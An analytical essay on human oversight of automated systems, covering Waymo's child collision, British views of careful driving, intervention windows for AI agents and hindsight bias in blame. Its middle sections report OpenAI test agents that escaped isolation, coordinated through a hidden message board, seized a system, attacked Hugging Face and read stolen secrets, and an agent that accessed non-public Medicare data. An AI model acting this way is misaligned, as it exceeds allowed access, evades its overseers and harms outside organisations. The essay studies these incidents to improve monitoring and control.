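Within days of one of its cars hitting a child, Waymo compared the car's performance with that of a modeled human driver. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that, based on its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Waymo presented the difference as proof of a safety benefit. The model was most likely NIEON, since the company did not announce ReD until June.

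Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the starting speed. Assume that the girl came into view all at once, that car and human would both brake at 7.5 m/s², and that the human would need 0.63 seconds to respond, the shortest time in Engström and colleagues' formula. To hit her at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 mph, the human must have been about 6 m away when she appeared. To hit her at 6 mph, the car must have begun braking after about 0.35 seconds. The gap between the two impact speeds then comes from 0.28 seconds of reaction time. With the same distance and reaction times, other starting speeds give these results:

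| Speed when the girl appears | Attentive human | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | hits her at 25 mph | hits her at about 22 mph |
| 17 mph | hits her at 14 mph | hits her at 6 mph |
| 15 mph | hits her at about 9 mph | stops 0.7 m short |
| 13 mph | stops 0.1 m short | stops 1.7 m short |

This suggests that the automated car would have stopped in time had it been going 2 mph slower, and that an attentive human at 13 mph would have done better than the automated car did at 17 mph. It is not a reconstruction, because a slower car would have reached the spot later, when the girl might have been somewhere else. If Waymo used NIEON, its simulated human could not have chosen to drive at 13 mph, because the model started at the car's actual speed of 17 mph.

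Waymo's claim may therefore be correct and still leave out what a careful driver does before an emergency. A careful driver could not have known, as a present-state observer would have, that a child was about to step out of the fifth car, but could have expected that children might get out of cars queuing beside a school at drop-off time. Whether that justified driving slower than 17 mph, already well under the limit, is a matter of judgement that a model cannot inform if it takes the speed as given.

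Comparing the car with a different human driver would have favoured Waymo. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes Riggs, a University of San Francisco academic, who pointed out that many people speed in school zones and that a faster car would have hit the girl much harder. So the car probably did better than a typical driver, and better than a never-distracted driver going at the same speed, but it is less clear that it did better than a careful driver.

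On 28 January, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It wants to establish whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians, a question the model leaves out. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also intends to examine how the system is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact.

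NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, while the NTSB, working from video, describes an SUV waiting in a queue. Drivers might be expected to treat either as a place where a child could appear, but investigators will need to establish what was visible before deciding what was foreseeable. Police also reported that she crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

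When the NTSB released its preliminary account on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's opening document contains questions but no findings. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) covers a separate matter, NHTSA's later recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

### What the British public means by "careful and competent"

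Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles under which authorised automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act does not specify how good such a driver is, so the government commissioned research on what the public thinks the phrase means.

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers attended separate workshops. The sample is not nationally representative, but participants had time to hear from an expert and work through examples.

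Participants described careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours: anticipating hazards, staying aware of the surroundings, choosing a speed to suit the conditions and showing consideration for others. Few thought of it in terms of casualty rates. Non-drivers in Stirling, discussing a scenario with a child in the road, expected an automated vehicle to anticipate hazards and adjust its driving to the situation. This expectation is much closer to NHTSA's question about Santa Monica than to Waymo's answer.

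Participants disagreed about how many drivers meet the standard. One person thought half did, while others wanted automated vehicles to match or beat the top 5%. Most found the average driver too low a benchmark. The share of those surveyed who considered "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The researchers link the increase to an explanation that the phrase meant well above average.

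Participants who reviewed a scenario with an incident rarely accepted any mitigating circumstances. They concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incident. The researchers warn against an unrealistic expectation that automated vehicles will eliminate all collisions. Participants may have judged so severely partly because they knew that something had gone wrong in each scenario. A reference driver model is useful here because it allows for some crashes. In Scanlon and colleagues' simulations, even a driver who never looked away failed to prevent six of sixteen fatal collisions.

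Participants didn't want excessive caution either. Some drivers in Norfolk worried that hesitant vehicles would frustrate everyone else, and non-drivers there wanted vehicles to react in proportion to the hazard and not overreact to birds. A model that brakes for a car two lanes away would not meet that expectation. Other qualities participants expected, such as common sense and intuition, are hard to model.

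Respondents were asked afterwards which evidence they would trust most. Of the 84, 35 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world safety outcomes, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Many also distrusted information from the companies, and nobody wanted manufacturers to "mark their own homework". The only published estimate of what a human would have done in the Santa Monica collision comes from Waymo. An independent body could repeat Waymo's simulation with a range of approach speeds, so that the result would also account for how a careful driver approaches a school.

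## When a human can step in on an AI agent

An AI agent is software that carries out a task on a computer by choosing its own steps, such as searching websites, running programs or sending messages. Its supervisor, like a driver or pilot, needs enough time between the first warning and the latest moment when stepping in would still be effective. But an agent can take dozens of steps while a person reads about the first one, and one person may supervise thousands of agents.

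*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes meaningful human control as the capacity to make informed choices in time to influence a system. Liu and Xu argue that autonomous systems now act faster than people can react, which makes direct supervision impossible. This is true of supervising every step, but most software agents, unlike a car at motorway speed, can safely pause, so a designer can make them wait for a human.

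### Actions that nobody can take back

A car's latest effective moment depends on its speed and brakes. An agent's depends on when it does something irreversible, such as sending a message, deleting the only copy of a file or publishing private data. If the agent acts at time t, people can undo the action for a period u, and an intervention takes a time h to have any effect, then

latest effective moment = t + u − h.

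Suppose an agent's log shows that the agent is about to delete the wrong database. The agent deletes it 10 seconds later, and a halt takes 5 seconds to work, so the supervisor has 5 seconds of available time. If the supervisor needs two minutes to read the log, understand it and act, the margin is −115 seconds. If deleted data can be restored for an hour, the margin is about 58 minutes.

An undo period doesn't help when an agent discloses a confidential file, because people who have read it still know what it said. Undoing an action also can't reverse everything that happened in the meantime. If an agent shuts down a service and someone restores it, customers have still gone without it for hours.

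The first irreversible action is likely to come sooner when many copies of an agent are running. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful step in the next hour, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. The risk is higher if the agents share what they find, because one agent's discovery can help the others.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. At ten seconds per item, one person would need more than eight days without a break to read all the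 messages and files. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

### Four forms of intervention

In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue that a designer has to specify when an agent must involve a human, which human, what that person can do and how the request reaches them. The time available and the information needed depend on the form of intervention.

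| Form | When the human can act | What the human must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | For as long as the agent waits | The proposed action, what it would affect and whether anyone could undo it |
| Undo period | Until the period ends | What the agent changed, how to reverse it and how much time is left |
| Alert | From the alert to the irreversible action | What set off the alert, which agents are involved and what they can reach |
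| General power to halt | At any time | Which agents are running and whether the halt has worked |

Approval gives the human the most time. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent's request includes the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any constraints. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), a proposal for agents that defend computer networks, would also show the likely consequences and the options for overriding the agent. It requires two people to approve an action that affects user accounts or services for customers.

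Requiring human approval takes up people's time. Cheng and Cheng point out that continuous human intervention would cancel out the efficiency gains of automation, so they reserve it for actions that are risky, uncertain or subject to a policy. Approval also protects only against actions that the agent has to submit, so an agent that finds another route to the same result doesn't need approval.

An undo period lets the agent act first and gives people time to reverse the action. Kang and colleagues would allow this for actions such as cutting one computer off from a network, if people can reverse them within a set time and have rehearsed doing so. If a rehearsal failed or recovery took too long, the agent would lose the authority to act alone until a new test succeeded.

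Herrmann gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder goods. A person can reject the order or change its quantity or timing. Unlike an emergency stop, this kind of intervention corrects one case and lets the system carry on as before. Herrmann considers review a precondition for it, since a person has to see an order to correct it.

An alert saves people from watching all the time, but if the monitor misses a problem, nobody is alerted. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they aren't sure that something is wrong. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

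A general power to halt an agent requires the least understanding of what it is doing, but the person using that power must be able to reach every copy. Kang and colleagues call for at least two independent ways to halt an agent, and require that halting reduce what the agent can do. Reaching every copy can be hard, as OpenAI's shutdown of an evaluation shows. According to the company's incident report of August 2026, staff began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and had blocked new launches by the next day. By 23 July, teams had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July staff found and shut down another version. OpenAI is now building tools to halt agents by type or task across the company.

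### The probability of an override

A stop button is of little use if nobody qualified can press it in time. Kang and colleagues therefore propose measuring

P = Pr(qualified override within τ, given the agent's control state and the time),

where τ is the time limit. The control state can be advisory, reversible, high-impact or halted. In the advisory state, a human approves each proposal. In the high-impact state, the agent can take serious actions that people have authorised in advance and review afterwards.

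Kang and colleagues would estimate the probability of an override from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channels work and who is on call. For example, suppose the person on call responds promptly to 95% of alerts, the override channel works 98% of the time, and the person understands the problem and acts within the time limit in 80% of cases. If these are independent, the probability of an override is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 74%.

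This is a foresight measure, because an organisation can calculate it before anything goes wrong. Like the controllability classes for cars, it is based on the share of cases in which people cope. But records of acknowledged alerts omit cases in which the monitor raised no alert. If the monitor in the example detects only 60% of dangerous actions, the chance of an override falls to about 45%.

Even an accurate estimate of this probability would not show that an override prevents harm. In one of Kang and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a defence agent mistakes an approved file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a service that customers use. The scenario passes their tests for override time and recovery despite the outage. In the other scenario, an agent locks out legitimate users across an organisation and involves a human only afterwards, so it fails the oversight test. Kang and colleagues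 have not measured the probability in a working security team, and they let each organisation set the time limit.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

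The first confirmed disclosure of data from Hugging Face's systems came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Staff had to stop the agents before then to prevent the intrusion entirely. The table gives the time left after each signal, based on the dates and times in OpenAI's report.

| Date | Signal | What staff recognised at the time | Time before the first disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents use a shared software store as a message board and reach the internet without permission | A team saw message-board activity and some of the internet access | About 45 days |
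| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store | Nothing until 5 July | 14 days |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network activity | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, saw the message board and advised that the run need not stop | About 2 weeks |
| 5 July | An alert follows the store's failure under heavy use | Responders found that agents had taken control of the store, and took it offline | 5.4 days |
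| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nothing until the investigation that began on 19 July | About 3 days |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity by internal accounts | Staff linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs | None: it came 8.3 days afterwards |

Staff began the lasting shutdown at 17:37 on 19 July, so the actual margin was about −8.5 days. As with the drivers in recorded crashes, this figure doesn't depend on which signal counts as the first warning, but the time a careful supervisor would have had does. Under the hindsight standard, that time is at least 45 days, because it is now clear that the activity in May was an early form of what happened in July.

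Applying the foresight standard requires a closer look at 5–7 July, when staff did intervene. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. These measures worked at first, and three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July failed. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, and on 9 July one of them got past the network controls through a previously unknown weakness.

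Staff could not have been expected to foresee that weakness or the choice of Hugging Face as a target, but they didn't need to predict either to keep the test paused. They knew that agents in this test had taken control of a system meant to help contain them, so it was reasonable to expect another attempt. A longer pause would have delayed research, while a further escape could harm people outside the company. That harm would be so much worse than a delay that even a small probability of escape would justify waiting.

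The case for stopping the run on 27 June is somewhat weaker, because the responders had not yet discovered that agents controlled the store. They knew, however, that the agents were communicating and using the store to reach other parts of the network. That day might still have counted as a success under a measure of override probability, since qualified people received the alert, investigated it and were able to stop the run. They decided not to, so the main failure was in judgement rather than access or speed.

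OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." This wording overstates the role of hindsight. Staff received the alerts of 27 June and 5 July when they happened, so a judge who uses only foresight may count them. Hindsight adds the knowledge that they led to an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

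What an individual could have foreseen also depended on what colleagues passed on. One team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, and responders had seen the message board in June. Yet according to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the board existed or how much the communication mattered. A pooled-evidence observer would have put these facts together. It is reasonable to expect an organisation to do some of this itself when its own staff have already noticed the facts.

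OpenAI recognised other signals in the records only when it reviewed them after the attack. During one of the main model's training runs, agents increasingly probed parts of their environment they were not supposed to use, and their unauthorised sharing of information became more serious. METR found that agents' written reasoning showed them joining the attack while recognising that it was outside their task. OpenAI had been monitoring such reasoning mainly in the coding agents its staff used, not in research tests.

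METR's findings are independent evidence of what the agents did, but not of what staff knew. OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies were outside METR's scope, and METR did not see the company's report before publication. The account of who noticed what therefore comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge its response.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. With a 30-minute limit, that would leave a margin of over 23 hours. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what this attack looked like, so catching it again is an easy test. A fairer test would use incidents the developers had not seen, mixed with ordinary activity, and count false alarms. Staff would also have to act on the alert, which they didn't do on 27 June.

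The new rule might have made more difference on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The alert came at 12:03. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to other systems. Staff began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. If the alert had paged staff at once and they had still been unsure after 30 minutes, the rule would have called for a pause by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes staff could already tell which runs to pause, although they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later.

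Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked.

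### The Medicare files

There is no record of any human receiving a warning before the irreversible action in the Medicare incident. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it was between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

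The last chance to prevent the disclosure was just before the agent opened the first non-public file. A present-state observer could have stopped the agent then, and a pooled-evidence observer might have taken the failed attempt at the other agency as a warning. The people actually involved had no time to step in, because no alarm reached them.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days later, after a review of billions of agent runs. The company was reviewing past training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The reviewers therefore knew better than staff did in June what kind of behaviour to look for. A live monitor also has to keep false alarms rare, because each one might require a pause. At one false alarm per million runs, a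 billion runs would produce a thousand.

Still, a foresight judge can ask whether OpenAI should have had a better monitor by 18 June. Three weeks earlier, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission. That justified monitoring other agents more closely, but nobody could have known from it that one would enter a government portal, or which run to stop.

The Australian government didn't detect the intrusion either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to find out why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have become known without the company's email.

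OpenAI sent that email on 10 September, 29 days after its security team documented the breach. It went to a public address for security reports, where staff at the agency that runs Medicare's systems first saw it almost 36 hours later. The agent's run was long over, so telling the agency was not a takeover, but it gave the agency its first chance to look for the weakness and close it. Until then, someone else might have used the same weakness.

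Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers, he answered, "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting," as quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But judging the delay hardly requires hindsight, because OpenAI knew by 12 August that its agent had entered a government system and could have told the agency that much while it investigated the rest.

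Kwon also said that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. He said this allowed the company to notify the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another hack, about a week before the hearing. Notification took 84 days in the Medicare case, but the alarm still did not lead anyone to stop the agent before the New South Wales hack.

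## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of blame

People who judge a failed takeover nearly always know it failed. Even if they intend to use the foresight standard, two biases can make the human supervisor look worse than the evidence at the time would justify. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it ended badly, even when one's view of the odds stays the same.

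The rule for a justified intervention, p × L > C, helps separate hindsight bias from outcome bias. A judge with hindsight bias sets p, the probability of harm, too high and concludes that the supervisor should have stepped in. A judge with outcome bias may have p right and still condemn the supervisor for accepting the risk. Giving judges the true odds would correct the first error but not the second.

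### Whatever happened looks likelier

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing what had happened. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence added that presented one of the outcomes as true. For three of these groups, the sentence was false.

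| Outcome of the war | Estimate by students who did not know the outcome | Estimate by students who believed this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Whichever outcome the students believed had happened, they thought the account had pointed towards it. This held in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, which covered four events. On average, being told that an outcome had happened raised the probability students gave it by 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled its odds. The less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more its odds rose.

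Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. In an accident inquiry, the same shift could make one alert among hundreds look like the obvious warning.

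Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave that outcome by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of other people who did not know the outcome. Students who knew it guessed 8.7 points higher than students who didn't. This task closely resembles applying the foresight standard, which also requires a judge to work out what someone who didn't know the outcome would have expected.

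People misremember their own forecasts too. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated, before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, how likely various events were. When asked again later, they remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they had actually given. A supervisor who recalls sensing trouble before a crash may therefore be sincere but wrong, so a note or message written at the time is better evidence.

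Later research suggests that the average effect is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more likely, which they call small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. With a difference of 0.39, if one person who knows the outcome and one who doesn't are chosen at random, the one who knows will rate the outcome as more likely about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

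Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures but gives no sample sizes, and a small study can easily miss an effect of this size. Given the meta-analyses and the large replication, the bias is probably real, but it is less dependable than Fischhoff's 24 out of 24 suggests.

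### The same flood, before and after

A modest shift in probability can reverse a verdict when the odds are close to the threshold for acting. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, showed how large the effect on verdicts could be. In their study, 76 Stanford students listened to a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could collect under the bridge and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage.

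Some students acted as members of a planning committee, deciding whether to hire the operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Both groups heard practically the same testimony, and the jurors had instructions to use only the information available when the city made its decision. Both groups also had the same rule, p × L > C with the figures filled in, under which the precaution was reasonable if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

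| Group | Favoured the precaution | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, before any flood | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Jurors, after the flood | 15 of 26 | 58% |
| Jurors, after the flood, told to consider other outcomes | 14 of 25 | 56% |

Overall, 57% of the jurors thought the city should have hired the operator, against 24% of the committee. Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 55 percentage points. Kamin and Rachlinski also point out that a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame in a way that a committee meeting does not.

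The committee members who rejected the precaution put the chance of a flood at 7% on average. If knowing about the flood doubled the odds they gave, as it roughly did in Fischhoff's first experiment, their estimate would rise to 13% and the verdict would change. Jurors gave higher estimates overall, which fits hindsight bias.

But the jurors may have reached a verdict first and then chosen a number to match. Jurors who found against the city put the chance at 18% on average, close to the 16% given by committee members who wanted the operator. Kamin and Rachlinski think the 10% threshold pulled people's estimates towards it, and that hindsight bias still drove the verdicts. They acknowledge that their data arguably can't show whether the estimate or the verdict came first. If the verdict did, outcome bias could have contributed to it.

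### Good decisions that end badly

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to fix the odds so that judges have no reason to revise them. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) did this first with medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

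Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this and similar decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the outcome was good. Most of the students who were asked afterwards said outcomes should not count. Four said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four showed the bias in their ratings.

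Participants might have suspected that a real physician knew more than the description included, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. His decision to take the $200 also scored higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

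Each participant in these experiments saw both endings, which might have suggested to them that the ending mattered. In a final experiment, 111 students each saw only one. They read about another student who chose decks of cards for both of them, once a deck with an unknown mix of colours and once an ordinary deck. For 58 participants, the unknown deck came first. In that order, switching decks makes more sense after a loss than after a win, because a losing card is evidence that the unknown deck is a bad one. Yet when the other student lost both times, 12 of these participants became less willing to let that student choose for them again and 3 became more willing. When the other student won both times, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. The 53 participants who read about the ordinary deck first also favoured the winner.

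*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first experiment online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The outcome again affected how people rated the decision. This is much stronger evidence than the original result from 20 students.

Outcome bias can also protect people. The captain of Flight 1549 landed on the river and everyone survived, partly through luck. If the water had been rough and passengers had drowned, his reasoning would have been the same, but these experiments suggest that people would have judged it more harshly. A supervisor who ignores an alert may never have to explain why if no harm results.

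### Blaming the human behind the automation

When a supervised car crashes, people can blame the driver, the car or its manufacturer. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) tested how people divide the blame. Participants read about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame for the death and how much each had caused it.

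In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver swerved into a pedestrian. Participants mainly blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and treated humans and machines about equally. In other stories, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. In these stories, the human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in the first study and 13 points higher in the second.

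The gap came from leniency towards the machine. A machine that made a mistake as the main driver scored 68 when another machine failed to correct it, but 57 when a human failed to correct the same mistake. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so differences in expected ability do not explain the result. They also did not blame the second driver more for having had the last chance to act. The gap disappeared in a third study, in which the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so the finding may not extend to every kind of crash.

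Awad and colleagues see a similar pattern in reactions to the 2016 Tesla crash, in which neither the automation nor the driver braked for a truck. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a film, but investigators found no evidence of this. According to the law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, outcome bias leads people to assume that those who cause accidents were careless. The rumours are consistent with this, but one case can't establish why people believed them.

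Researchers at Delft University of Technology examined whether people blame a driver less when they think the driver was less able to act. They recruited 250 people for an online experiment in 2022 and analysed the answers of the 238 who passed the attention checks. Each person read one of five stories in which a partly automated car drove well for a long time and then asked the driver to take over in an emergency, and the driver failed to prevent a crash. The driver was either attentive or had been distracted for seconds or minutes by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind.

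Participants rated the driver's awareness, ability to take over and responsibility for the crash on scales from 0 to 100. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower on awareness than attentive ones, and they rated drivers they considered less aware as less able to take over. But they held distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible, and lower ability ratings did not significantly reduce blame. The results are compatible with blame falling by at most about 2 points for every 10-point drop in ability. The car and its manufacturer received far less blame than the driver in every version, and distraction did not shift any blame to them.

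Many participants explained that the driver had agreed to supervise the car and should have expected that it might fail. In effect, they blamed the driver for an earlier choice, because the driver could have foreseen the danger of looking away even if nobody could have recovered in the seconds that remained. This reasoning applies better to a driver who turned on a film than to one whose mind drifted, but participants blamed both about equally. Whether such blame is fair is a separate question, since about four in five participants had rarely or never driven a partly automated car, and the stories did not explain how hard it is to stay alert while supervising one.

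The Delft experiment therefore measured whether people take a driver's ability into account when they assign blame, but it did not measure hindsight bias because every participant knew about the crash. Awad and colleagues' participants also always knew that the pedestrian had died. To measure hindsight bias in judgments of supervisors, researchers could give two groups the same record of a drive, tell only one group that it ended in a crash, and ask both how likely a crash had seemed and what the driver should have done. People who weren't told about the crash might blame the driver considerably less, or they might still blame a driver who was watching a film.

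### When a crash is evidence

Changing one's mind after an accident is not always a bias, because a crash can provide information about the risk or the person that a judge should consider.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome is a reasonable clue to a bad decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Suppose that 1 supervisor in 10 is careless, and that careless supervisors crash ten times as often as careful ones. If a judge knows only that a supervisor crashed, the chance that this supervisor was careless is

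(0.1 × 10) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 53%.

The crash justifies raising the estimated chance that the driver was careless from 10% to 53%. But if a recording of the driver's eyes, hands and pedals then shows that the driver was careful throughout, the crash is no longer evidence against them. The outcome should carry less weight as the record of what a supervisor saw and did becomes more complete.

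An outcome can also be evidence about the risk. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four wars exactly like the one in his experiment, two of which the Gurkhas won. On learning that the Gurkhas won another, the judge may reasonably raise the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory above 50%. When the odds are known for certain, as with a fair roulette wheel, another result gives no reason to change the estimate.

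An accident can improve the estimate of a risk, but the better estimate is mainly useful for later decisions. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had good reason to think that pilots were less likely to use the cutout switches than the designers had assumed. Under the foresight standard, that knowledge counts in judging what Boeing and the FAA did in the following months, but it doesn't count against the Lion Air crew, who could not have learned from their own accident.

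Kreis, Hermann and colleagues (2025) set out to replicate a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating*. In the 2023 study, people estimated values, learned some of the correct answers, and then remembered their estimates as closer to the truth than they had been. They also became better at estimating values they had not seen before. Hindsight bias may therefore be partly a side effect of useful learning, which would help explain why telling people to ignore an outcome works so poorly.

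People may also underestimate dangers until something happens, which Kamin and Rachlinski call a foresight bias. If the committee members had this bias, the jurors' estimates may have been closer to the real risk of a flood. The experiment shows that the two groups disagreed, but not which was right about the risk. Even if the jurors were right, they could still have been wrong to find the city careless, because under the foresight standard a city is answerable for what a reasonable official would have estimated beforehand.

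### Remedies

Kamin and Rachlinski review experiments in which researchers warned participants about hindsight bias, urged them to try harder or rewarded them for unbiased answers, and none of these measures worked. Other strategies against bias have been effective in various areas, as Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) note in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*.

One strategy for reducing hindsight bias is to consider how events could have turned out differently. In the flood experiment, the judge gave one group of jurors this instruction at the start and again at the end, and the defence lawyer asked them to imagine that no flood had occurred. Of these jurors, 56% found against the city, compared with 58% of jurors who did not get the instruction. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a reduction as large as 25 percentage points.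 In the studies where the method had reduced the bias, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list facts that supported other outcomes. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that would require jurors to write down alternative outcomes. An accident inquiry could ask its members to do the same before they discuss what the operator should have done.

Criteria fixed beforehand can still lead to different verdicts if they depend on a judge's estimate of the odds. Everyone in the flood experiment had the same 10% threshold, but their verdicts diverged because they disagreed about whether the flood's probability was above it. A criterion based on observable facts leaves less room for such disagreement. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, for example, a reviewer can check the elapsed time and the staff's findings without estimating how likely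 an attack was. But someone still has to judge whether the rule itself was reasonable, and the same biases can affect that judgment if they make it after an accident.

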